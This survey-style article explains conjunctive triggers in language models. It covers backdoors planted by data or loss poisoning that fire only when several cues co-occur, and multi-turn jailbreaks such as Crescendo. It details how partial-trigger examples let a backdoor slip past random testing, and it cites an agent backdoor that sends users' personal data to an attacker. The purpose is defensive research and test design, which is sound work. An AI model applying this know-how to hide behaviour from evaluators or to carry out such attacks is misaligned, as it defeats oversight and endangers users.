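# Conjunctive triggers: unsafe AI behavior that needs several input elements together

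## What a conjunctive trigger is and why random tests miss it

A conjunctive trigger is a combination of input elements that makes an AI model behave unsafely, although each element alone gets a normal response. The elements can be words, topics, images, dates or earlier turns of a conversation. An attacker can plant such a trigger by tampering with a model's training examples, and something similar can arise in a model that nobody tampered with. Both kinds are hard to catch before release because testers mostly try one element at a time or draw requests at random, and neither method is good at finding combinations.

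Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a prompt. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Because nobody writes down the rules the model follows, a developer cannot search the source code for a line like "if A and B and C, misbehave".

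Suppose a coding assistant writes sound code except when a request concerns payroll, asks for PHP code and carries a date in December. Then the assistant leaves out the input checks, the lines that verify what a user typed before the program acts on it. The program still runs, but anyone who can reach the salary form can enter something the program should have rejected, and perhaps read or change other people's records.

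The payroll assistant is invented, but similar behavior has been found in real models. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, found that changing a single character of a prompt can flip a coding model's output from secure to vulnerable. Missing input validation is one of the flaws they studied, and no attacker had tampered with the models. A closer match is in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by the security company CrowdStrike. When asked for PHP code to handle payments, the model produced a secure program. When the prompt also said the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote passwords or similar secrets straight into the code and read user data insecurely. CrowdStrike does not know the cause and thinks it unlikely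 that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

### The terms

Payroll, PHP and December are *cues*, which are input elements that a trigger may require. The trigger is *conjunctive* because all of its cues must be present (a logical AND). A December request for payroll code in Python is a *partial trigger* because it has only two of the three cues.

Cues can come from outside the text that the user types. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) represents a trigger as a yes-or-no function of the current input, the surroundings (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the stored memory and the state of the software that gives the model its tools and permissions. The December date could easily come from the surroundings, since operators often put today's date into hidden instructions ahead of the user's message. A tester who runs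 the bare model in a chat window might never supply that date.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when its trigger is present. Attackers usually plant one through *data poisoning*, which means adding or altering training examples. NIST, the US standards agency, adds in its 2025 glossary that the trigger must be rare in normal operation so that users don't grow suspicious. Requiring several cues at once is an easy way to make a rare trigger from ordinary words. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, measured accidental activation rates of about 1% for a one-word trigger and 0.1% to 0.3% for triggers of two to five words.

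A *jailbreak* is a prompt that a user writes to get around a model's restrictions, and it requires no tampering. Jailbreaks can also be conjunctive, for instance when a conversation builds up to harm through turns that each look innocent.

Two rates describe how well a trigger works. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the full trigger that produce the unsafe behavior. The *false trigger rate* is the share of inputs without the full trigger that produce it. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a two-cue backdoor that made a model label the emotion of a message as "joy". The full trigger had a success rate of 100%, and no kind of partial or misplaced trigger set off the backdoor more than 2.06% of the time. The same model trained without the poisoned examples already answered "joy" on 16.5% of the full-trigger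 inputs, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the clean model's rate on the same inputs.

### AND, OR, XOR and looser conditions

Two cues can be present or absent in four combinations, and a truth table lists what happens for each. Under OR, either cue is enough to trigger the behavior. Under XOR ("exclusive or"), exactly one cue must be present.

| Payroll | PHP | AND | OR | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
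| no | no | normal | normal | normal |
| yes | no | normal | unsafe | unsafe |
| no | yes | normal | unsafe | unsafe |
| yes | yes | unsafe | unsafe | normal |

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an AND condition of this form, with a marker word and a minimum input length as the two cues. The model answers normally in the three of four cases where at least one cue is missing.

Random requests satisfy the AND condition far less often than OR or XOR, though the three columns look about equally complicated. Suppose 1 request in 100 concerns payroll, 1 in 50 asks for PHP, and the two are unrelated. Among 10,000 random requests, about 298 satisfy OR, 296 satisfy XOR, and 2 satisfy AND. A tester who tries each cue alone also finds OR and XOR immediately but misses AND.

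Some conditions fall between OR and AND. In an "any *k* of *n*" condition, the behavior appears when at least *k* of the *n* cues are present. *Optimal Threshold Padlock Systems* (2020), which is about physical locks that open for a large enough group of key holders, notes that 1 of *n* is an OR and *n* of *n* is an AND. A condition can also depend on order. *HAMLOCK* (2025), which is about backdoors split between a model and the chip it runs on, distinguishes plain AND/OR combinations from sequential triggers, where several patterns must appear in a set order, and from temporal triggers, where a counter must first reach some number of uses.

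*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses "multi-trigger" both for distinct triggers in the same model (an OR) and for components that jointly form one condition (an AND). The two call for different defenses, because removing any one component of an AND prevents the behavior, while finding one trigger in an OR leaves the others in place. *LoRAScan* (2026), on backdoors in small add-on modules for language models, distinguishes the two and reserves "composite" for triggers that need every component. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of an OR in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*. They planted three name phrases as triggers in one small model, and each worked on its own about 88% to 91% of the time, nearly as well as when it was the only one planted.

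A long fixed phrase is different because the attacker designed it as a single cue, with the words side by side in one order, and a plain text search can find it. But the model may learn something looser than what the attacker wrote. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model trained to switch its output from English to French when it sees a harmless three-word Latin phrase. The switch still happens in five of the six possible word orders, so the trigger is closer to an AND over three words than to a phrase. In experiments by Sivapiromrat and colleagues, however, reversing the words of the trigger "James Bond" made it much less effective. The full phrase succeeded about 87% of the time and either word alone 41% to 43%, against a base rate of roughly 20%, so the two words together added about 67 points, compared with some 20 for each word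 alone.

*BadEngram* (2026), which attacks a memory component inside language models, found a third pattern. The exact token sequence worked 96.6% of the time and a reversed or shuffled one about 0.1%, but the first five tokens alone worked 79.75% of the time. The learned condition was something like "enough of the sequence, in the right order". One therefore cannot infer the learned condition from the attacker's design, and a defender who has found one working trigger still has to find out which parts of it matter.

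### The arithmetic of rarity

Back to all three cues. Let 1 request in 100 concern payroll, 1 in 50 ask for PHP and 1 in 20 carry a December date, each independently of the others. Multiplying gives 1 in 100,000 for the full trigger. A tester who draws 10,000 requests at random can expect this:

| Requests that contain | Rate | Expected among 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| payroll | 1 in 100 | 100 |
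| PHP | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| December | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| payroll and PHP | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| payroll and December | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| PHP and December | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| all three | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

The chance that not one of the 10,000 requests has all three cues is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905,$$

or about 90%. The test report would look excellent. It would list a hundred payroll requests, two hundred PHP requests and five hundred December requests, every one of them free of the planted flaw.

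Even 10,000 clean random tests should provide little reassurance. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the payroll trigger, and suppose the trigger, when present, always works and is easy to recognize. After 10,000 clean tests, the tester's probability should fall only to about 47.5%. For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, the tester needs about 300,000 random requests. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives corresponding figures for higher failure rates: 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many tests.

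Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks where this stops being practical. For any harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from 100,000 tests shifts the odds between that rate and half of it by less than a factor of two. The payroll trigger's rate is just below that threshold. Such tests are still good evidence about common harms. At a rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds by a factor of two.

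Random tests dilute false trigger rates in the same way. Only about 17 in 10,000 random requests contain exactly two of the three cues. A backdoor that misfired on all of them would still have a false trigger rate of just 0.17% on random traffic. The rate is therefore informative only when testers measure it on partial triggers, as Huang and colleagues did.

A tester who happens to hit the trigger may not notice, because coding models also leave out checks for ordinary reasons. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no special context. At that rate, 10,000 tests yield about 1,900 flawed programs, and one more, for a payroll page, would not stand out. A real condition may also just make flaws more frequent. When the context was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the vulnerable share rose to 27.2%. Whether that is a conjunctive effect depends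 on the rates for the control system alone and for Tibet alone. By the usual statistical standards, reliably telling 27% from 19% takes around 400 answers with the context and 400 without it. If the context turned up in only 1 request in 100,000, random sampling would need some 40 million requests to collect the 400 answers with it.

Users do send enough queries to hit such a trigger. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process daily. An assistant with a million requests a day would receive the payroll trigger about ten times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that behavior nobody saw in development is likely to become prominent in use. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper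 Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling becomes infeasible at probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

It is possible to estimate the probability of a rare behavior without waiting for it to occur. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behavior, even when it usually does not, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to much larger numbers of queries. This worked fairly well for misuse, where forecasts from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the risk at 90,000 in 86% of cases. But the method needs a trend in risk to extrapolate from. If partial triggers are no riskier than any other request, the riskiest of 900 ordinary queries give no sign that risk jumps when the full trigger is present, and the forecast would probably miss it.

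### When the cues are correlated

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is correct only if the cues occur independently, and in real requests they do not. If we know only how often each cue occurs separately, the full trigger could be as common as the rarest cue, 1 in 100, or could never occur.

Positive correlation between the elements makes the trigger easier to find with random tests. At a firm whose payroll system runs on PHP, for example, half of the payroll requests might ask for PHP, and one in ten of those might come in December because of year-end changes. The full trigger then occurs in 1 request in 2,000. Ten thousand random requests from that firm contain about five, and the chance of missing them all drops from 90% to under 1%. The firm's users also encounter the trigger fifty times as often.

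Negative correlation between trigger elements is a particular problem because it can hold in the test set but not in use. A company that writes all its payroll code in Java will never find the trigger in its own logs, however many it samples, but its customers may write theirs in PHP. Correlation can also change over time. If "December" means the date of the request, the trigger rate is 1 in 5,000 throughout December and zero in the other eleven months, or about 1 in 60,000 averaged over the year. A test in June that uses the current date cannot find the trigger at any sample size.

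### Where a defender can act

The first opportunity is testing before release, with better-chosen inputs. A tester can deliberately write a payroll request in PHP with a December date, however rare such requests are in traffic. Kaur considers a procedure that exposes an unsafe model 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on a safe one 10% of the time. One clean run of it carries as much evidence as about 4,400 random prompts aimed at a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. However, the tester doesn't know which three cues to combine.

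A defender with access to the weights or training data can inspect the model for traces of a planted trigger without first having to guess a request that activates it.

The remaining place to catch a trigger is the running system, where a filter can examine every input as it arrives, including triggers no tester thought of. But each cue is ordinary on its own. Only 1 payroll request in 1,000 also has the other two cues, so a filter that blocked all payroll requests would block 999 harmless ones for each dangerous one.

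None of the three fully covers the others' gaps. Matsuoka works through examples in which a scan of the released model finds nothing because the harmful condition enters later, through stored memory or an added tool, and in which a prompt filter acts too late because the condition is already in that memory.

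## How poisoned training data teaches a model to wait for every cue

To plant the payroll trigger, an attacker would start with training examples in which a December request for PHP payroll code gets a program without input checks. With only these examples, the model would probably misbehave too often. It might drop the checks from all payroll code, or from everything it writes in PHP, and ordinary testing would soon reveal the problem. To make a model misbehave only when all three cues are present, an attacker usually has to add *partial-trigger examples*, which pair only some of the cues with a normal answer.

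### What full-trigger examples leave open

In a simplified case, the only cues are payroll and PHP, and the clean training data contains neither. The poisoned examples contain both, so no training example has only one cue. Four rules therefore fit the data equally well: the model could leave out the checks when payroll is present, when PHP is present, when either is present, or only when both are.

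In general, *n* cues can be present or absent in 2^*n* combinations. Huang and colleagues set aside the full trigger and the case with no cues, which leaves

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n}{k} = 2^n - 2$$

partial combinations. That is 2 for two cues, 6 for three, 30 for five and 1,022 for ten. The behavior could be on or off in each of them, so the number of rules that fit the data is 2 raised to the power 2^*n* − 2. For the three-cue payroll trigger it is 64, and only one of the 64 is the AND that the attacker wants.

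Training does not particularly favor a rule that requires every cue, and the model in Huang and colleagues' experiments did not learn one. Each prompt had an instruction describing the task and an input, which was the message whose emotion the model should name. One cue was an ordinary adverb in the instruction, and the other was an ordinary adverb in the input. The team *fine-tuned* LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. The table shows the share of test inputs on which it produced the attacker's answer, "joy", when the full-trigger examples amounted to 3% of the original training set.

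| Test input | Full-trigger examples only | Single-cue examples added | Misplaced-cue examples also added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full trigger | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Instruction cue alone | 0.9% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| Input cue alone | 100.0% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Both cues in the instruction | 89.8% | 54.2% | 2.1% |
| Both cues in the input | 99.9% | 46.1% | 1.6% |
| Cues swapped | 87.2% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
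| Input cue alone, in the instruction | 86.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Instruction cue alone, in the input | 0.7% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

When every poisoned example contained the full trigger, the backdoor fired on nearly everything that contained the input cue, wherever that word appeared, and almost never on the instruction cue alone. The model had learned a one-word trigger, although the attacker had designed it to require both cues. The 100% success rate on the full trigger did not reveal that the instruction cue had no effect.

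### What partial-trigger examples add

Huang and colleagues then added examples with one cue in its proper place and the correct emotion as the answer. Misfires on single cues dropped to between 3% and 7%. But when both words were in the same part of the prompt, which never happened in training, the backdoor still fired about half the time, because the model had learned which words mattered but only loosely where they belonged.

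The count of 2^*n* − 2 misses these cases because it applies only when each cue can appear in just one place, as with a word paired with an image patch. Words can go anywhere in a prompt. If each of *n* words can be absent or appear in any one of *n* parts of the prompt, there are (*n* + 1)^*n* arrangements. One is the full trigger and one has no cues, which leaves (*n* + 1)^*n* − 2 others. That is 7 for two words, shown in the seven lower rows of the table, and 62 for three words.

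The team did not need all seven in training. They added three more kinds of example: both words in the instruction, both in the input, and the two swapped. The false trigger rate then fell to 2.1% or less in every case. A clean model wrongly answers "joy" on 2.2% to 3.0% of the same inputs. By this measure the backdoored model misfired no more often than the clean one, so a tester who tried single cues would have noticed nothing.

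The "3% poisoning" in this result counts only the full-trigger examples, so it understates how much data the attacker changed. Each of the five kinds of partial-trigger example makes up another 3%, or 15% in total. In a training set of 16,000 messages, that comes to 480 full-trigger examples and 2,400 partial ones. The partial ones all carry the right label, so a reviewer looking for wrong answers would pass every one of them. Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process and can easily add this many examples. The volume would matter more to someone who can slip only a few hundred examples into another company's data.

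The proportions of poisoned examples also have to be right. When full-trigger examples made up 1% of the training data, GPT-J-6B, another open model, had a success rate of 81.5% but also misfired on 32.9% of inputs with only the instruction cue. At 3%, the success rate was 96.2% and the misfire rate was 3.4%. Halving the partial-trigger examples at that level raised the misfire rate to 35.1%. More poisoned data could also weaken the full trigger. For the model BLOOM-7B, going from 3% to 5% cut the success rate from 94.5% to 76.7%, while false triggers fell from about 2% to about 1%. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate the cue words with normal answers. At 10%, the success rate was back near 100%.

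A careless attacker therefore leaves a backdoor that a tester can find by trying one cue at a time. It is hard to predict which cue alone will trigger it. At 1% poisoning, LLaMA-13B misfired mostly on the instruction cue (17.0%, against 4.8% for the input cue), while the larger LLaMA-30B misfired mostly on the input cue (39.4%, against 0.6% for the instruction cue).

Real training data helps the attacker in one respect because it already contains many partial triggers with normal answers. At the rates assumed earlier for the payroll trigger, a clean set of 100,000 requests has thousands with a single cue but fewer than 200 with a pair. If an attacker relied only on these natural examples, the backdoor would be most likely to misfire on pairs, so a tester who goes beyond single cues should start with pairs.

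If adding a cue never switches the behavior off, a model that answers normally whenever exactly one cue is missing will also answer normally when more are missing. For the payroll trigger, training on the three pairs would then cover all six partial combinations, and a ten-cue trigger would need 10 kinds of example instead of 1,022. Neural networks need not follow this rule, so the exponential growth in combinations may or may not be a real burden on attackers. Huang and colleagues expect that dividing a prompt into many parts would make it hard to prevent every misfire. They tried triggers of three and four words, which succeeded almost every time. However, they reported only how often the model fired when all the words were present, so the results don't show whether it also fires when some are missing.

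### Cues in different turns of a conversation

Chat gives an attacker more places to put a cue, since it can be in a message the user sent several turns earlier. Two 2024 studies built backdoors with cues spread across turns, and their training data included examples that contained only part of the trigger.

In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, Hao, Yang and Lin (2024) used topics as cues. In one version, a user first asks a harmful question about robbery, which the model refuses, and later asks one about drugs, which it answers. In the other, the earlier topic is banking, which is harmless, and the later one is robbery. The poisoned conversations already contain a kind of partial-trigger example, because the model behaves normally when only one topic has come up. The team also added thousands of conversations in which the model refuses after a single harmful topic.

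On Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, the robbery-and-drugs backdoor worked in 94% of 100 test conversations. A clean model, trained on the same data without the poisoned conversations, gave the unsafe answer in 12%. When only one harmful topic appeared, the backdoored model refused 96% of the time, slightly more often than the clean model. The banking version of the backdoor worked 93% of the time, compared with a 3% rate of unsafe answers from the clean model.

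Hao and colleagues then *realigned* the model, as a cautious company might do with one from an outside supplier, by training it further on 10,000 helpful answers and 10,000 conversations with refusals of harmful questions. The success rate on Vicuna-7B fell only to 72% for robbery and drugs and to 71% for banking and robbery. With 100 test conversations, these figures have a margin of about 9 points either way. On a smaller model, TinyLlama-1.1B, realignment reduced the success rate of a backdoor that needed only the robbery topic from 78% to 10%, while the rate for one that needed both robbery and drugs fell from 76% to 65%.

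Their explanation is that the backdoored model already gave good answers on data like the realignment set, so the extra training barely changed its weights. Safety training mostly covers one harmful topic at a time. When a trigger needs two topics, a refusal about robbery alone repeats what the attacker's data already taught the model, which is to behave safely when only part of the trigger is present. Adding more of these examples therefore helps slowly. The team planted a backdoor in a TinyLlama model with 14,000 examples, and it still worked more than half the time after they realigned the model on 40,000. Training on conversations that combine several harmful topics might work better, but the study did not try it.

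In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) put one cue in each of the first two user messages and trained the model to refuse a harmless request once it had seen both. They took the idea from secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a message into pieces that reveal nothing unless enough of them are combined. In their partial-trigger examples, which they call half triggers, only one of the two messages contains a cue, and the assistant's answer is unchanged. They tried three kinds of cue: rare letter strings, a person's name in front of the message (as in a chat log), and strings found by an optimization program.

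On Mistral-7B the full trigger worked 79% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the kind of cue and the amount of poisoning, and a single cue set it off between 0% and 11% of the time. Results on Llama-3-8B were much less tidy. Success ranged from 63% to 99.7%, and single cues misfired at rates from 0.4% up to 60%. The results for rare strings on Llama-3-8B show why one needs the rate with no cue at all:

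| Share of poisoned data | No cue | First cue only | Second cue only | Both cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 35.5% | 38.3% | 37.8% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 13.7% | 30.6% | 59.8% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 8.2% | 99.7% |

At 5%, the model often refused when given only one cue, but it had become too ready to refuse in general, and a single cue raised the rate by only two or three points over no cue. At 10%, the second cue alone acted as a partial trigger, with a refusal rate 46 points above the baseline. By 20%, the model came close to refusing only when both cues were present, although the first cue alone still raised refusals noticeably.

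The team also tested Mistral-7B with the cues arranged differently. They swapped the two cues, moved the second one from the second user message to the third, or left it out and used the first cue twice. The ranges cover three levels of poisoning.

| Kind of cue | As trained | Swapped | Second cue one message later | First cue twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare strings | 96–99% | 70–85% | 65–68% | 19–74% |
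| Names | 85–98% | 86–98% | 51–60% | under 0.3% |
| Optimized strings | 79–99.7% | 79–99.6% | 12–76% | 6–76% |

The order of the cues mattered little, especially for names, whereas reversing the two-word phrase "James Bond" removed much of its effect. A gap of one message between the cues mattered more. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the model forgetting earlier text, but the training conversations always had the cues in the first two messages, so the experiment can't rule out that the model learned that position as part of the condition.

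Repeated cues gave the oddest results. When the cues were names, two copies of the first did nothing, so the model had learned to require two particular names. When they were meaningless strings, two copies of the first often triggered the behavior, as though the condition were closer to "two strange strings". The half-trigger examples never contained the same cue twice, so training did not rule this out. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of gap with words in the wrong part of the prompt. Such gaps give a defender some hope, since an attacker may not think of every input that nearly matches the trigger.

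### Length and turn number as cues

A cue can be a property of the whole conversation instead of something the user writes. Two studies from 2026 combine a cue of this kind with a word.

*MetaBackdoor* uses as a trigger the length of the input in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The signals that language models use to track word order also carry information about length. One version of the backdoor was meant to require both a marker word and a minimum length. Its training data contained equal numbers of examples with both, with only the marker, and with only the length. The marker still began to set off the backdoor in inputs below the minimum length, and the combined trigger decayed toward a one-word trigger.

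The researchers call this feature dominance. A rare word is either present or absent, but an input one token below the length limit looks almost the same to the model as one at the limit. The boundary was blurred even when length was the only cue. In one test with a 64-token limit, the backdoor fired on 15% of inputs with 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. The two-cue backdoor began to follow the limit after the researchers gave more weight to normal examples with lengths near it. When length was the only cue, the same change lowered the peak success rate somewhat, much as heavier poisoning had done in BLOOM-7B.

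Huang and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they paired a word with a colored patch in an image. The patch alone almost never caused a misfire, but the word alone did so more than 60% of the time in some cases. When a trigger combines a strong cue with a weak one, the strong cue alone is therefore the partial trigger most worth testing.

Length also differs from a word as a cue because a conversation can grow long enough without anyone typing anything unusual. *MetaBackdoor* includes a simulated assistant that had learned, with length as the only cue, to send the conversation to an outside address. It did so correctly in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 75% of those with 700 or more.

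In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) used the number of turns as the trigger instead. Chat software marks where each message begins and who wrote it, and a model can use these marks to tell how far the conversation has progressed. Four open models with 4 to 8 billion weights learned to behave normally for eight replies and to give the attacker's fixed answer from the ninth onward. The attack succeeded 96% to 99% of the time, and fewer than 0.2% of the earlier replies gave the attacker's answer.

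Conversation length and turn number usually rise together, so the team tested them separately on one of the models. That model had evidently learned to respond to the turn number rather than the length. At the ninth turn, the backdoor worked 97% to 99% of the time, whether the conversation had about 1,800 tokens or 3,900. At the eighth turn, conversations of 3,800 tokens set it off only 0.16% of the time.

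When Lu and colleagues also required a rare letter string, success stayed between 96% and 99%, and at most 0.02% of replies without the full trigger misfired. The misfire rate covers every reply that lacked at least one cue, so replies with neither cue may lower it, but a rate this small leaves little room for misfires on one cue alone. A tester would have to type the right string in the ninth turn or later to trigger the behavior. Testing that deep costs several times as much per conversation, so a tester on a fixed budget covers fewer topics.

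The attack also enters the model differently. The attacker tampers with the part of the training program that computes the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The stored training data is unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack. The model is still taught not to respond to partial triggers, because the tampered program rewards normal answers wherever the full condition does not hold. The researchers removed the parts of the program that do this from a version of the backdoor whose only cue was the turn number. The success rate stayed above 99%, but the model also gave the attacker's answer on about 94% of the turns where it should have behaved normally.

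### Ordinary words from one field

The cues in most of these experiments are words that the attacker inserted. Zhang and Pei instead used terms that people in a field would write anyway. For people who stream video, one trigger was the name of the recording program OBS, a second combined OBS with the platform Twitch, and a third added a technical term to both. When a trigger's words appeared anywhere in the request, an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) looked up stored personal details about the user and sent them to the attacker's server.

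In tests on three open models with 7, 12 and 20 billion weights, the success rate rose slightly with the number of trigger words, from 94–97% for one word to 98–99% for five. The false trigger rate fell from about 1% with one word to 0.1% with four or five, and most of the drop came with the second word.

These numbers are good for an attacker, but they do not establish that the backdoor needs all five words. Zhang and Pei measured false triggers on 5,000 general requests, few of which would mention streaming software or dementia drugs, so a backdoor that fired on any one of its words could produce almost as few false triggers. The training they describe also does not teach the model to require every word, because the normal examples they mixed in contained no trigger words. Huang and colleagues' experience suggests that a model trained this way may respond to just one or two of the words.

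The flat end of the curve also raises doubts about whether the model waits for every cue. A rate of 0.1% is about five requests in 5,000. Five general requests are very unlikely to have contained all five terms of a streaming trigger, so something less than the full trigger was probably setting off the backdoor. Some triggers also overlap. If the same model learned both OBS and OBS with Twitch as triggers, its training did not teach it to require Twitch. Settling the question would take requests with four of the five terms, and a separate rate for each missing term.

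### Several independent triggers in one model

An attacker who wants reliability more than secrecy can use an OR trigger instead, where any one of several cues is enough, and this is much simpler to plant. Sivapiromrat and colleagues used 150 poisoned examples for each of their three name phrases and no partial-trigger examples, so the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to the number of triggers. The phrases worked about as well on a second model as on the one described earlier, and they worked better on a third, Gemma 2-2B, succeeding 95% to 99% of the time.

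Similar triggers strengthened each other. In a LLaMA model trained only on "James Bond", placing 20 other words between the two names cut the success rate from 87% to 44%, about the same as for "James" alone. The team then trained a model on several phrases that it represents similarly, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". With the same 20 words in between, "James … Bond" worked 86% of the time, and fragments of the phrases also became more effective.

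Adding more triggers to the training data broadens the condition the model learns, whereas partial-trigger examples narrow it. The model learns from each new trigger that another input should set off the behavior, but it gets no examples of similar inputs that should not. As a result, more of a tester's near guesses will set it off.

### Larger and newer models

Whether large models are easier or harder to backdoor in this way is unclear, and the studies contradict one another. Huang and colleagues concluded that larger models are harder, because they need more poisoned examples before the backdoor becomes reliable. Theirs is the only one of these comparisons that varies size within a single family of models for a trigger with several cues. The success rates are uneven:

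| Full-trigger examples | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 3% | 100.0% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the 30-billion-parameter model's drop at 5%. At 1% the smallest model did worst, and at 3% the largest did better than the middle one. The researchers repeated the evaluation three times, but that does not average out chance differences in training. Such drops also happen in small models, such as BLOOM-7B.

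Tong and colleagues agree that smaller models learn the backdoor more easily, but they compared Mistral-7B with Llama-3-8B, which come from different companies and differ in much more than one billion weights. Hao and colleagues concluded the opposite. Their success rate for robbery and drugs rose from 76% on TinyLlama-1.1B to 94% on Vicuna-7B, and they expect the danger to grow as chat models get larger. These two models also differ in their training, and both are small by current standards.

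The more recent results slightly favor the view that size makes no difference or helps the attacker. Zhang and Pei found that success rose by a point or two from the 7-billion to the 20-billion model, again across different families. *MetaBackdoor* has the cleanest design. It tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion weights, and the success rate was close to 100% at every size. But length was the only cue in that test, so it shows that larger models can learn an unusual cue, not that they wait for a second one.

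The largest model in these experiments is LLaMA-30B, from 2023. The largest recent one is gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, but Zhang and Pei measured its false triggers only on general requests. For a model of that generation and size, the false-trigger rate on near-complete triggers would be more informative than another success rate close to 100%.

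## Multi-turn jailbreaks and other harmless-looking parts that are unsafe together

Models that nobody has tampered with can also respond unsafely to combinations of inputs. A model may refuse a dangerous question when a user asks it outright, then answer it late in a long conversation. It may help with every step of a fraud because no single step looks fraudulent. The parts look harmless, as the cues of a planted trigger do, but researchers have to check whether the failure needs all of them, because one part might have been enough, or the attacker might have succeeded by making more attempts.

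### Why earlier turns change a reply

A chat model never receives the latest message by itself. Each time the user writes, the software passes the model the whole conversation again, and the model continues it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the reply at turn *t* as

$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where *q* is the user's latest message and *H* contains all the earlier messages and replies. Two conversations that end with the same message are therefore different inputs, and the model may refuse in one and answer in the other.

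A message such as "And the second one?" can be understood only from earlier turns in the conversation. Earlier turns can also make a harmful answer register as less harmful inside the model, as Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. The team studied Crescendo, a jailbreak that approaches a harmful request through innocent-looking questions. They took the final answers from five successful conversations and ran them through Llama-3-8B with more or less of the preceding conversation. A small classifier then estimated from the model's internal activity how much of each answer registered as harmful. That share tended to fall as the team added earlier turns, usually most sharply with the first one, even though the wording of the answer stayed the same.

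The content of a conversation seems to matter more than the number of turns. When the team pasted a whole conversation, including the replies, into one user message, the jailbreak generally still worked and the classifier's results were nearly identical. *M2S* (2025) likewise found that multi-turn jailbreaks rewritten as one message can work as well as the originals or better.

Conversation history also affects performance on ordinary tasks. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of 48 tasks when its earlier replies stayed in the conversation and 90% when they did not. A model can therefore behave differently after several turns without having a flaw specific to its safety training.

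### How to test for a conjunction

Suppose a model refuses a request at first but answers it in 60% of four-turn conversations. Perhaps every earlier turn is necessary, which would make the trigger a strict AND. Perhaps each turn makes an answer a little more likely. Or perhaps the model answers this request one time in five anyway, and the conversation gave the attacker four chances. Four independent tries at 20% succeed with probability

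$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^4 \approx 0.59,$$

with no help from the history at all.

The table uses invented rates to show how a tester could tell these explanations apart.

| Test | Strict AND | Gradual build-up | Extra attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full conversation | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| Final request alone, one try | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| One earlier turn deleted | 1% | 40% | 49% |
| Final request alone, four separate tries | 4% | 19% | 59% |

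If deleting any one turn makes the rate of unsafe responses collapse, the trigger is a strict AND, meaning that it needs every turn. Deleting turns does not distinguish build-up across turns from the effect of extra attempts, so the tester also has to run the attempts separately. Reordering the turns shows whether their order matters.

The test can mislead if the last message depends on earlier ones for its meaning. A model that gives a harmless reply to "And the second one?" has not refused anything, so the tester should also try a version that spells out the request. The tester also has to decide what to do with the model's later replies after deleting a turn. The recorded replies may refer to the missing turn, while new ones vary by chance, so each variant needs several runs. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) shows one way to run such a test, though on ordinary tasks. It replaced one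 earlier assistant reply at a time with a neutral placeholder and scored the final answer again, which gave 1,440 usable results from 977 conversations. A jailbreak test would also have to replace the user's messages this way.

### Single-turn and multi-turn success rates

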